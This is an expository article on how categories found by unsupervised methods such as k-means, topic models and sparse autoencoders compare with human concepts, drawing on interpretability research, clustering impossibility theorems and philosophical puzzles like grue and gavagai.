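# How categories that AI models discover without supervision map onto human concepts

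## Discovered categories, human concepts and what a label claims

Unsupervised learning algorithms look for structure in data that nobody has labelled. They often produce categories, such as groups of similar customers or themes in a newspaper archive. Each category is represented by numbers and has no name. A person, or now often a language model, examines the items in the category and writes a label such as "legal disputes" or "Arabic script". The label uses human vocabulary to describe a category that did not come from that vocabulary, so it may fit well, badly, or in some odd way that is hidden by its brevity. The fit now matters in AI safety because researchers extract millions of categories from inside language models and hope to oversee the models partly by reading the labels.

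### How categories arise without labels

The simplest common method is k-means clustering. Suppose a program has turned each of 1,000 photographs into a list of numbers, so that every photograph is a point in a space with many dimensions. The analyst picks a number of clusters, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres, often at random, and gives every point to the nearest centre. Then it moves each centre to the average of its points, hands out the points again, and repeats until nothing changes. It is trying to find clusters $S_1,\dots,S_k$, with averages $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, that make this sum small:

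$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in S_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

That is the total squared distance between the points and their own centres, which is calculated without using the word "bird". The result depends on the numbers that describe the photographs, on $k$, and to some degree on the starting positions. Raising $k$ lowers the best achievable total, which reaches zero when every photograph has its own cluster, so the analyst cannot use the total alone to determine how many kinds of animal there are.

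Topic models do a similar job for documents, except that one document can belong to several categories at once. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document as a mixture of topics. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is then $\sum_t p(w\mid t)\,p(t\mid d)$, where $t$ runs over the topics. Fitting the model means searching for topics and mixtures that make the real documents likely. Words that often appear in the same documents end up with high probability in the same topic. If "court", "judge", "appeal" and "sentence" head the list, the analyst could label the topic "law" or "criminal trials" equally well, since nothing in the mathematics favours either name.

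The third method works on neural networks. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

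Here $x$ is the activation, a list of $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $z$, a much longer list with one number for each entry in the dictionary. Those entries are the features. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ holds one row of weights per feature, $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the results up or down, and the function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, so that on any one input most features are silent. The decoder goes back the other way. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength in $z$. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

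$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that sum is penalized. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the penalty uses strengths because a plain count of active features would give training almost no slope to follow. They also note that designers usually fix the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making any feature inactive, by shrinking the numbers in $z$ and stretching the columns to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

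The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active parts, whether or not those parts are meaningful to people. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on human-labelled activations to detect a concept they have chosen. An SAE supplies thousands of such classifiers, and people must work out afterwards what each one detects. Researchers also choose how many features the SAE has. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

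### Why single neurons proved too mixed to name

Many neurons, which are the individual entries in such an activation, respond to a jumble of things, so they are hard to name directly, even though that would be simpler than using a dictionary. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if a layer of $n$ neurons reacts to far more than $n$ features, its neurons must on average respond to more than one each. Superposition can work because most features are absent most of the time, and because a space with many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly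 at right angles. A combination of neurons can also respond to a single thing even when each neuron in it responds to several. For example, several neurons might each respond to the phrase "social security" and to other things, but if those other things do not overlap, only that phrase activates all the neurons together.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and mixed neurons do not prove it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced superposition in tiny networks and found clean and mixed neurons in the same layer, as researchers also see in real networks. But mixing can arise without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts perfectly there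 and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron.

### What counts as a human concept

The comparison also needs a definition of a human concept, but philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views, on which a concept is a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The ability view gives the most convenient test for sorting photographs. On this view, to have the concept of a cat is, roughly, to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A comparison can therefore use both the cases a concept covers and people's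 ability to apply it to new cases. Someone who had memorised a list of 200 bird photographs but couldn't tell whether a new photograph showed a bird would not have the concept of a bird.

How people sort things is an imperfect guide to what a concept covers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes what a concept refers to from how people apply it. For example, a person who wrongly believes that arthritis occurs in muscles may still be thinking about arthritis. People also classify atypical members of a category more slowly and less accurately than typical ones. Cultures categorize differently too, and even the distinction between cutting and breaking is not universal. Comparisons between a model's categories and human concepts usually rely on records of how people sorted things, so some of the mismatch in any score may come from the people.

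Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not humans could describe it. In this sense, a discovered category can be a concept without being a human one. Discovered categories also extend to new cases. K-means assigns any new photograph to the cluster with the nearest centre, and an SAE's encoder gives a value for any activation. A discovered category and a human concept can therefore agree on every case so far and differ on the next.

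### Three claims in one label

A researcher who labels a feature "Arabic script" could mean that the feature is active on Arabic text, that turning it up makes the model produce Arabic, or that the model relies on it when dealing with Arabic. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws the same distinctions for sentiment. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help steer the model's output towards a sentiment, or carry the model's own decision about sentiment, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

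The Arabic feature is a real one, and Bricken and colleagues tested it with unusual care, beginning with the inputs that activate it. Arabic characters occupy known ranges of the standard character codes, so a program can score any token for Arabic script without a human judge. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. Because activation varies in degree, somebody has to choose a cut-off before the feature defines a category with members. The feature also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), which activated a different feature instead.

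A claim about inputs can easily be wrong if it is based only on the strongest examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label without other support as weak evidence. They ask that it predict the feature's behaviour on unseen cases, including near misses that should not activate the feature. The same caution applies to a labelling pipeline, in which a language model writes the label and a test scores it.

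Finding out how the feature affects the output takes a separate experiment, because an SAE learns only from activations and could pick up a pattern in the text that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore set the Arabic feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Their model had only one layer, though, which leaves little room for a feature to respond to one thing in the input and affect something different in the output.

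In deeper models, what activates a feature does differ from what the feature promotes in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 words its direction most favours when projected onto the model's vocabulary. An input score measured how often the tokens that activate the feature appear in that list, and an output score measured how much artificially boosting the feature raises the probability of words in the list. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In late layers the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both.

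Two of their features show how this affects a label. One, in layer 8, fires on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers strongly amplified it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read the word "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of zero: none of the tokens that activate it most are in its list of "hair" words. Yet moderately amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone who labelled these features from their inputs would expect the first to steer the model towards "primary" and would not associate the second with hair. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested labels against both inputs and outputs, and found that combining input-based and output-based methods worked best.

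The remaining claim, that the model itself uses the distinction, is the hardest to establish, because even a successful edit may not act through the route the model normally uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model small enough to follow by hand, adapting a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. The activation has three entries, and the output is the sum of the second and the third. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first entry differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could change the output but is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

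Now suppose a feature reads the first two entries together, and we copy A's value along that direction into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises from 0 to 1, matching A's. The third entry, which the model normally uses to tell A from B, does not change. Instead, the edit moves information from an entry the model ignores into one it was not using. Because the feature's value differs between A and B, and editing it switches the output, a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model uses this feature to tell them apart.

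Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the behaviour, and whether the effect is limited to that concept. If removal changes nothing, the model may not need the feature, or it may be able to produce the same answer another way.

### How a discovered category can relate to a human concept

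A matching score is relevant only to the claim about inputs. It compares the inputs in the discovered category with the inputs that fall under the human concept. At best, the two sets are identical or nearly so. The Arabic feature at high strength falls short of this because, although almost every token in the category is Arabic, some Arabic tokens are missing from it.

In *splitting*, one human concept is spread over several features, each of which covers part of it. Bricken and colleagues found this with base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and one of 16,384 had many more. A related effect is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases where a more specific one fires instead. In *merging*, a single discovered category covers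 several whole human concepts. The single base64 feature is a merger if letters and digits are treated as separate concepts.

A *cross-cutting* category includes part of a human concept and things outside it. One feature in the smallest dictionary fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose, but also on words like "special" and "this". No ordinary part of speech covers exactly those cases. They belong together because a mathematical noun phrase tends to follow them, and the feature raises the probability of words such as "denominator". If two systems of categories cut across each other like this, statements in one may have no simple translation into the other, a situation known as ontology mismatch.

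Finally, a discovered category may have no human counterpart. This is hard to establish, because people may not have found the right description yet. Of the three base64 features in the dictionary of 4,096, one responded more to letters, one responded more to digits, and the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers then noticed that the third responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They worked out that it detects base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a category no one had thought to look for.

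All of these relations depend on which human concept the category is compared with. A category of flying animals cuts across "bird" but matches "flying animal".

To illustrate the difference between splitting and cross-cutting, suppose that 200 of the 1,000 animal photographs show birds. An algorithm finds a category that a person would call "animals in the air". It contains 250 photographs, of which 150 show birds and 100 show other animals, such as bats and butterflies. The algorithm also finds a category of 80 photographs, all of water birds, and another of 110 photographs, all of land birds.

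*Precision* is the share of a category's members that fall under the concept, here 150 out of 250, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of the concept's cases that the category catches, 150 out of 200, or 0.75. The *F1 score* combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

It reaches 1 only if both are perfect, and it falls towards 0 if either does. Simple accuracy would score poor matches far too highly. An empty category would get 80% because it correctly excludes the 800 photographs without birds, and "animals in the air" would get 85%.

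| Discovered category | Photographs | Birds | Precision | Recall | F1 against "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in the air | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Water birds | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Land birds | 110 | 110 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Water birds and land birds together | 190 | 190 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The two bird categories are pieces of the right concept, and their union scores 0.97, although all three categories have similarly mediocre scores on their own and "animals in the air" even scores higher than "water birds". A union can't fix "animals in the air", because adding photographs doesn't remove the bats and butterflies. Even if another category added exactly the 50 missing birds, the result would be 200 birds among 300 photographs and an F1 of 0.80. Removing the bats and butterflies requires a second category that already separates them from birds,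 so that category would provide most of the separation.

Bricken and colleagues found that as a small dictionary grows, its features split and merge at once rather than simply dividing into finer ones, so the fine features will not always add up to the coarse one. A union of clusters can also match a concept too easily. If every photograph had its own cluster, a person could pick out the 200 with birds in them and report a union with an F1 of 1.00, but the person would have done all the sorting. A fair test requires choosing the clusters on one set of photographs and scoring their union on another.

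## Proofs and philosophical arguments about whether a unique mapping exists

In the photograph example, "bird" was the target because people already sort animals that way, but an algorithm doesn't start with those categories. Several theorems show that an algorithm can't find one correct way to divide up the photographs from the data alone. If it could, naming the resulting categories would be easy. Real algorithms always rely on assumptions too, so how well their categories match human concepts depends heavily on what those assumptions are and whether people share them.

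### Similarity depends on which properties count

The ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, shows that if every possible property counts equally, any two objects have the same number of properties in common, so we can't group objects by how many they share. We can treat a property as the set of objects that have it, so $n$ objects have $2^n$ possible properties. A set that contains two particular objects can include or exclude each of the other $n-2$, so every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties.

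Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D, can form eight sets: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {D}, {A, B}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}. If each set counts as a property, the swans share two properties, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Swan A and the duckling also share two, {A, D} and {A, B, D}, and so do swan B and the duckling. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

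Strange properties like {A, D} are easy to build from ordinary ones, even though nobody would put them on a par with being a swan. Suppose A is white and on the water, B is white and on land, and D is brown and on land. If only colour and place count, B has one thing in common with each of the others, while A and D have nothing in common. If we add a third property, being "white exactly when on the water", A has it because it is both, D has it because it is neither, and B lacks it. Every pair then agrees on exactly one of the three properties. There is no logical reason to call the new property less basic, since anyone who knows it and the colour can work out the place.

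Watanabe's theorem stops applying as soon as some properties count for more than others, which is the case in every clustering algorithm. K-means, for instance, compares photographs using numbers that make some differences large and leave others out. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) offers a more principled weighting, in which a property defined by a computer program of length $\ell$ gets the weight $e^{-\beta\ell}$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, all properties count about equally and the theorem applies again. When $\beta$ is large, only the shortest programs matter, and two objects are similar if a short program can produce one from the other.

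Favouring short descriptions is sensible, but a description's length depends on the language. A language could have a one-letter word for "white exactly when on the water" and need a phrase for "on the water". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description of anything by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could easily exceed the differences in length between short ones.

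### Three reasonable demands on a clustering method

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, started further along, with the distances between objects already given. A clustering method takes those distances and returns one division of the objects into groups. Kleinberg considered three properties that such a method might have:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged, so it makes no difference whether we measure in metres or feet.
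- *Richness*: for every possible division of the objects, some set of distances produces it.
- *Consistency*: if we move objects in the same group closer together and objects in different groups further apart, the groups stay the same.

No method can have all three properties. Suppose one did. By richness, it would put all the objects in one group for some set of distances, and each object in its own group for some other set. Say the smallest distance in the first set is 2 and the largest in the second is 10. Dividing the second set by 5 makes every distance in it at most 2, and by scale invariance each object is still alone. But we could also have reached these distances from the first set by moving objects in a single group closer together, so by consistency they must all still be in one group, which is a contradiction.

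K-means with a fixed $k$ avoids the contradiction by giving up richness, since it can return only divisions into $k$ groups. Consistency has attracted the most criticism of the three demands. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, give the example of six clusters arranged in pairs. Tightening each cluster and moving the pairs further apart can make three clusters the better description, even though the six are no worse than before. They conclude that the impossibility is largely an artifact of Kleinberg's formalism, and they propose scoring divisions instead of demanding a single answer. One of their scores divides each object's distance to its nearest cluster centre by its distance to the second nearest, then averages the results. It satisfies versions of all three demands, because consistency now requires only that the original division's score not get worse.

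This preserves the idea of a good clustering but does not make it unique. Ackerman and Ben-David offer several scores that meet their requirements, and these favour clusters of different shapes. Two long parallel chains of points do well on a score based on the weakest link within each cluster, but can do badly on one based on distances to centres.

Another way out is to let the method return groups within groups, so that it can keep both the six clusters and the three. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, proved that such methods can meet versions of all three demands while also giving the same result however the objects are named. Uncountably many methods do this, and uncountably many of those conflict with one another in ways that no larger hierarchy could reconcile. Still, every such method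 recovers clusters that are separated widely enough, and any finite collection of the methods shares a backbone of such clusters.

This is probably the most useful result here for comparing discovered categories with human ones. Reasonable methods will find the same groups when the data form tight clusters that are far apart, and people may well have a word for each group, but the results depend on the method when the groups blend into one another. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAE features, because several features can be active on the same input, and the features that Bricken and colleagues found at different dictionary sizes did not nest neatly.

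### Hidden factors that the data cannot identify

Some methods look for hidden factors that vary independently, such as the size and brightness of a shape in a picture. Researchers call a representation *disentangled* if changing one real factor changes only one number in it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee a disentangled representation without assumptions about both the model and the data.

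The core of the proof is easiest to see with two factors. Let $z_1$ be size and $z_2$ be brightness, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows the same bell curve with mean zero. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. Anyone who knows them can work out the size and brightness and draw the same picture. A program that draws pictures from $u$ therefore produces the same pictures, equally often, as one that draws them from $z$. But changing the size alone changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so a representation that is disentangled for one pair of factors is entangled for the other. An algorithm given only the pictures can't determine which pair is the real one.

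Rotation works for bell curves because it leaves a round cloud of points looking the same. Locatello and colleagues showed that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many re-mixings that leave its distribution unchanged. This includes uniform factors, whose distribution an ordinary rotation would change. They expect a similar result for factors that are not independent but did not prove one.

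They also trained more than 12,000 models to see what happens in practice. They used six methods on seven sets of images with known factors, with six settings of each method and 50 random starting points per setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without the true labels.

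SAE training can break the tie because it relies on the assumption that most features are inactive on any one input. Suppose an activation is $(1,0)$, with only the first factor present. In the re-mixed coordinates it becomes roughly $(0.71,0.71)$. The sparsity penalty rises from 1 to about 1.41, so training favours the original factors. This works if the factors are sparse. If they aren't, the SAE still returns a dictionary, and low loss alone doesn't show that the assumption was wrong.

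### Grue and gavagai

Philosophers had reached similar conclusions about human concepts by argument. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman defined a colour word, "grue", for objects that are either green and first observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for emeralds first dug up after that date.

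Goodman argued that whether a color word has a date in its definition depends on which words a person learned first, in reply to the objection that "grue" has one and "green" doesn't. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because we have a long record of using it successfully in predictions. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later gave a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

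The same difficulty applies to a feature labeled "green" that has matched the label in every test so far. More test cases rule out some of the other labels but never all of them.

In 1960, W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at the others. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but that requires translating "same", and translating it differently can make any of the rival readings fit the answer. Waiting until after the date would settle the grue case, but Quine argued that no amount of observed behaviour would settle the meaning of "gavagai".

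People studying a model have more evidence than Quine's linguist because they can read and edit every activation. Editing would distinguish a feature for rabbits from one for rabbits' ears if the two had different effects on the output. But this evidence could not decide between labels that fit the same inputs and the same effects. A similar problem arises when a pair of models learns to turn activations into sentences and back, because accurate reconstruction alone does not determine what the words mean.

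One of the three standard replies to these puzzles is that the world contains natural kinds, and good concepts pick them out. Emeralds are green because of their chemistry, and nothing in that chemistry changes on Goodman's date. The reply is convincing for emeralds, gold and perhaps birds, but much less so for legal disputes or furniture.

Another reply is that people share a sense of similarity. Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions include hue and brightness. A natural concept is a convex region, meaning that anything between two of its members is also a member. "Green" is convex, but "grue" isn't, because it jumps from green to blue at the date and leaves out the shades in between. However, someone who thought in terms of grue and bleen could lay out the space differently, so the reply depends on people actually having the first kind of space, and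 we can't assume that a neural network has it too. Even among people, a shared sense of similarity doesn't fix every boundary. Russian speakers have to choose between separate words for lighter and darker blue, where English speakers can just say "blue".

The remaining reply is that concepts serve interests. A zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes count for enough, but people who ride, feed or run away from animals have good reasons not to give stripes that much weight. This explains a lot of the agreement among people, and some of the agreement between people and language models, which learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes. But a model's training rewards it for predicting the next word. The feature that Bricken and colleagues found for words that come before a mathematical noun phrase is very useful for that, but it's hard to think of a human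 interest that would have led people to name it.

### Natural latents

The more optimistic natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the structure of the world leads many different minds to the same high-level concepts, much as anyone who wants to predict a gas will end up using something like temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every logically possible meaning. They also cite signs that separately trained networks converge on similar representations. They then prove a theorem about when translation between two minds is guaranteed.

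A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain what it observes but does not observe directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that once we know $\Lambda$, the parts tell us nothing more about each other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

*Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to recover $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, knowing either part leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

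Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can measure the temperature from either of two chunks that are far enough apart not to affect each other directly. Given the temperature, knowing the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk barely helps you predict those in the other. The parts have to be large enough, though. You can learn little about how a die is loaded from a single roll, but the loading is approximately natural if each part is a batch of 500 rolls, because you can learn a lot about it from any one batch.

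Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each uses a latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure of working out the value of her latent from Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is redundant, she can compute it from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone and get the same answer. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two answers are independent as well. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so once Bob's latent is known, Alice's has only one possible value. For the converse, Bob is free to use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. If Alice can work out her latent in both cases, she can compute it from either part alone, so it is redundant.

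The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches usually have the same majority, and seeing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

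Unlike the coin and gas examples, everyday concepts often meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose each bird photograph is split into a half with the head and a half with the tail. Either half is usually enough to recognise a bird, so "bird" is roughly redundant. But if half the birds are red all over and the rest are brown all over, the halves still share a full bit of information about colour even when we know the animal is a bird, so "bird" does not mediate between them. A latent that did mediate would have to include colour, species, lighting and much else, and some of that would show up in only one half, so the latent would not be redundant.

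The proof that Alice can work out her latent from Bob's uses only the redundancy of her latent, so "bird" can be recovered from any latent that mediates between the halves, even if "bird" itself doesn't. A model's whole activation might come close to mediating, but a single SAE feature almost certainly wouldn't. The theorem guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function could be extremely complicated or spread over hundreds of features. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

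Some concepts fail the redundancy condition, which is a more serious problem. Suppose one part of the record is what a person asserts and the other is what the person believes. Whether the person is lying depends on how the two compare. If the assertion and the belief are unrelated, and each is as likely to be true as false, neither alone gives any evidence about whether the person is lying. A general tendency to lie fits the condition better, because many separate batches of conversations would each reveal it, just as batches of rolls reveal a loaded die. The theorem therefore gives more reason to hope for translating lasting traits than single acts.

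The premise that a model and a person agree on predictions is also hard to meet. It needs to hold only for the parts in question, but a language model predicts the next word of most texts much better than a person does, and much of what it has learned may concern regularities that people miss.

### Counting distinctions and descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether human descriptions could cover everything inside a model. They treat each possible distinction as a set of the network's possible internal states. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets, by Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of those, so some distinctions must have no finite description.

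The mathematics is right, but it has very little to do with neural networks. The same argument shows that most sets of points on a ruler have no description. As in the ugly duckling theorem, the count includes every arbitrary set, so a set without a description need not be a concept. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these sets need mean nothing to the model, and that finding the distinctions a trained model really uses takes experiments. They also accept that there is no strict gap for a real network, which stores numbers with finite precision and so has finitely many states. For such a network, the remaining claim is that most sets of states would take impossibly long to describe.

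Unlike most possible categories, the ones people extract from models have short descriptions. For example, in a layer with 512 neurons, a feature might be active when a weighted sum of the neurons' values exceeds a cut-off. If each number takes 16 bits, the weights and the cut-off take 513 × 16 = 8,208 bits, or about a kilobyte. An arbitrary set of that layer's states could need $2^{8192}$ bits. Every SAE feature therefore has an exact and fairly short description in numbers. It remains open whether each feature also has one in concepts that people understand. Counting can't settle this, so researchers looking for representations with no human counterpart have to examine actual models.

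### Whether a model has one true list of features

Whatever the data allow, a trained network may itself contain a definite list of concepts for the SAE to recover. There is good evidence for a modest version of this idea, in which networks represent many of the things they compute with as directions. The Arabic feature is one example. The *strong feature hypothesis* goes much further. It holds that everything the network computes with is such a direction, and that each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. If that were true, a large enough dictionary with accurate labels would completely describe the model.

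A thought experiment shows how an SAE could mislead someone who believed this. In it, a model draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. Its next thirty layers draw whatever shape those numbers describe. One setting of the fifty numbers happens to produce a giraffe, but nothing in these later layers depends on the concept of a giraffe. An SAE trained on them would still probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe".

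The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose each of the fifty numbers has its own direction, these directions are perpendicular and of length one, and every number is 1 for a giraffe. Fifty shape features would reproduce that activation with a total penalty of 50. A single giraffe feature of length one, pointing in the direction of the activation, would reproduce it with a penalty of only $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. Training therefore favours species features over shape features, as long as the dictionary has room for all the species. The species labels would describe the inputs accurately and match zoological categories very well, but the list of features would misdescribe how the model draws.

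Defenders of SAEs can reply that the example is unlike a language model, which does a huge number of things but only a few at a time. A model doesn't usually process an animal's height and the grammar of a Latin sentence at once, so its features are sparse across tasks even if they combine freely within each one. A dictionary of limited size also has to cover all those tasks, so using fifty features for animal shapes may work better than using a thousand for species. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on how large a dictionary the researchers chose.

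Experiments on the model could help us decide between the two lists. Someone who understood the fifty numbers could set them to the values for a unicorn, and the model would draw one even if it had never seen one, whereas the list of species has no entry for a unicorn. The shape variables therefore let us predict what happens in new cases, which is a good reason to prefer them. But the experiment wouldn't single out furriness, size and tail length as the right variables, because we could replace size and tail length with their sum and difference, as in the proof about disentangled factors, and still get the unicorn. To prefer the original variables, we would have to find that later layers use size and tail length separately.

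Other variables might be hard to label even after researchers had found them. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and if a network had one, its value might not correspond to anything in the input or output. Looking at the texts that activate the counter would be a poor way to find out what it does, because its meaning comes from its role in the procedure.

Some of a system's knowledge may not be stored as a variable. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. When it chooses one move over another because of the search results, the network need not represent the reason anywhere. Language models may not search in this way, but they could have other abilities that come from combining many small computations. A list of features could omit those abilities, even if people had labelled every feature carefully.

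## Experiments in which the true categories are known

Nobody has a list of the categories inside a real language model, so it is hard to tell how many an SAE has found. Researchers can instead generate artificial activations from features they choose, train an SAE on the activations alone, and count how many of the features it recovers. They can also study a real model on a task whose answers a program can check, such as naming the first letter of a word.

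### Recovering planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, each multiplied by a random strength. In one version, all the features were equally common. In the other, as in real models, a few were common and most were rare, appearing in anywhere from about 6% of activations to about three in a million. The researchers trained four designs of SAE and gave each one the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

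They measured two things. The first was the share of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. The second was the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

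When common and rare features were mixed, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK, which keeps exactly the $k$ strongest features on every input, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which largely accounts for the gap between variance explained and features recovered. In this data, the most common 9% of features make up nearly 60% of all appearances, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rest.

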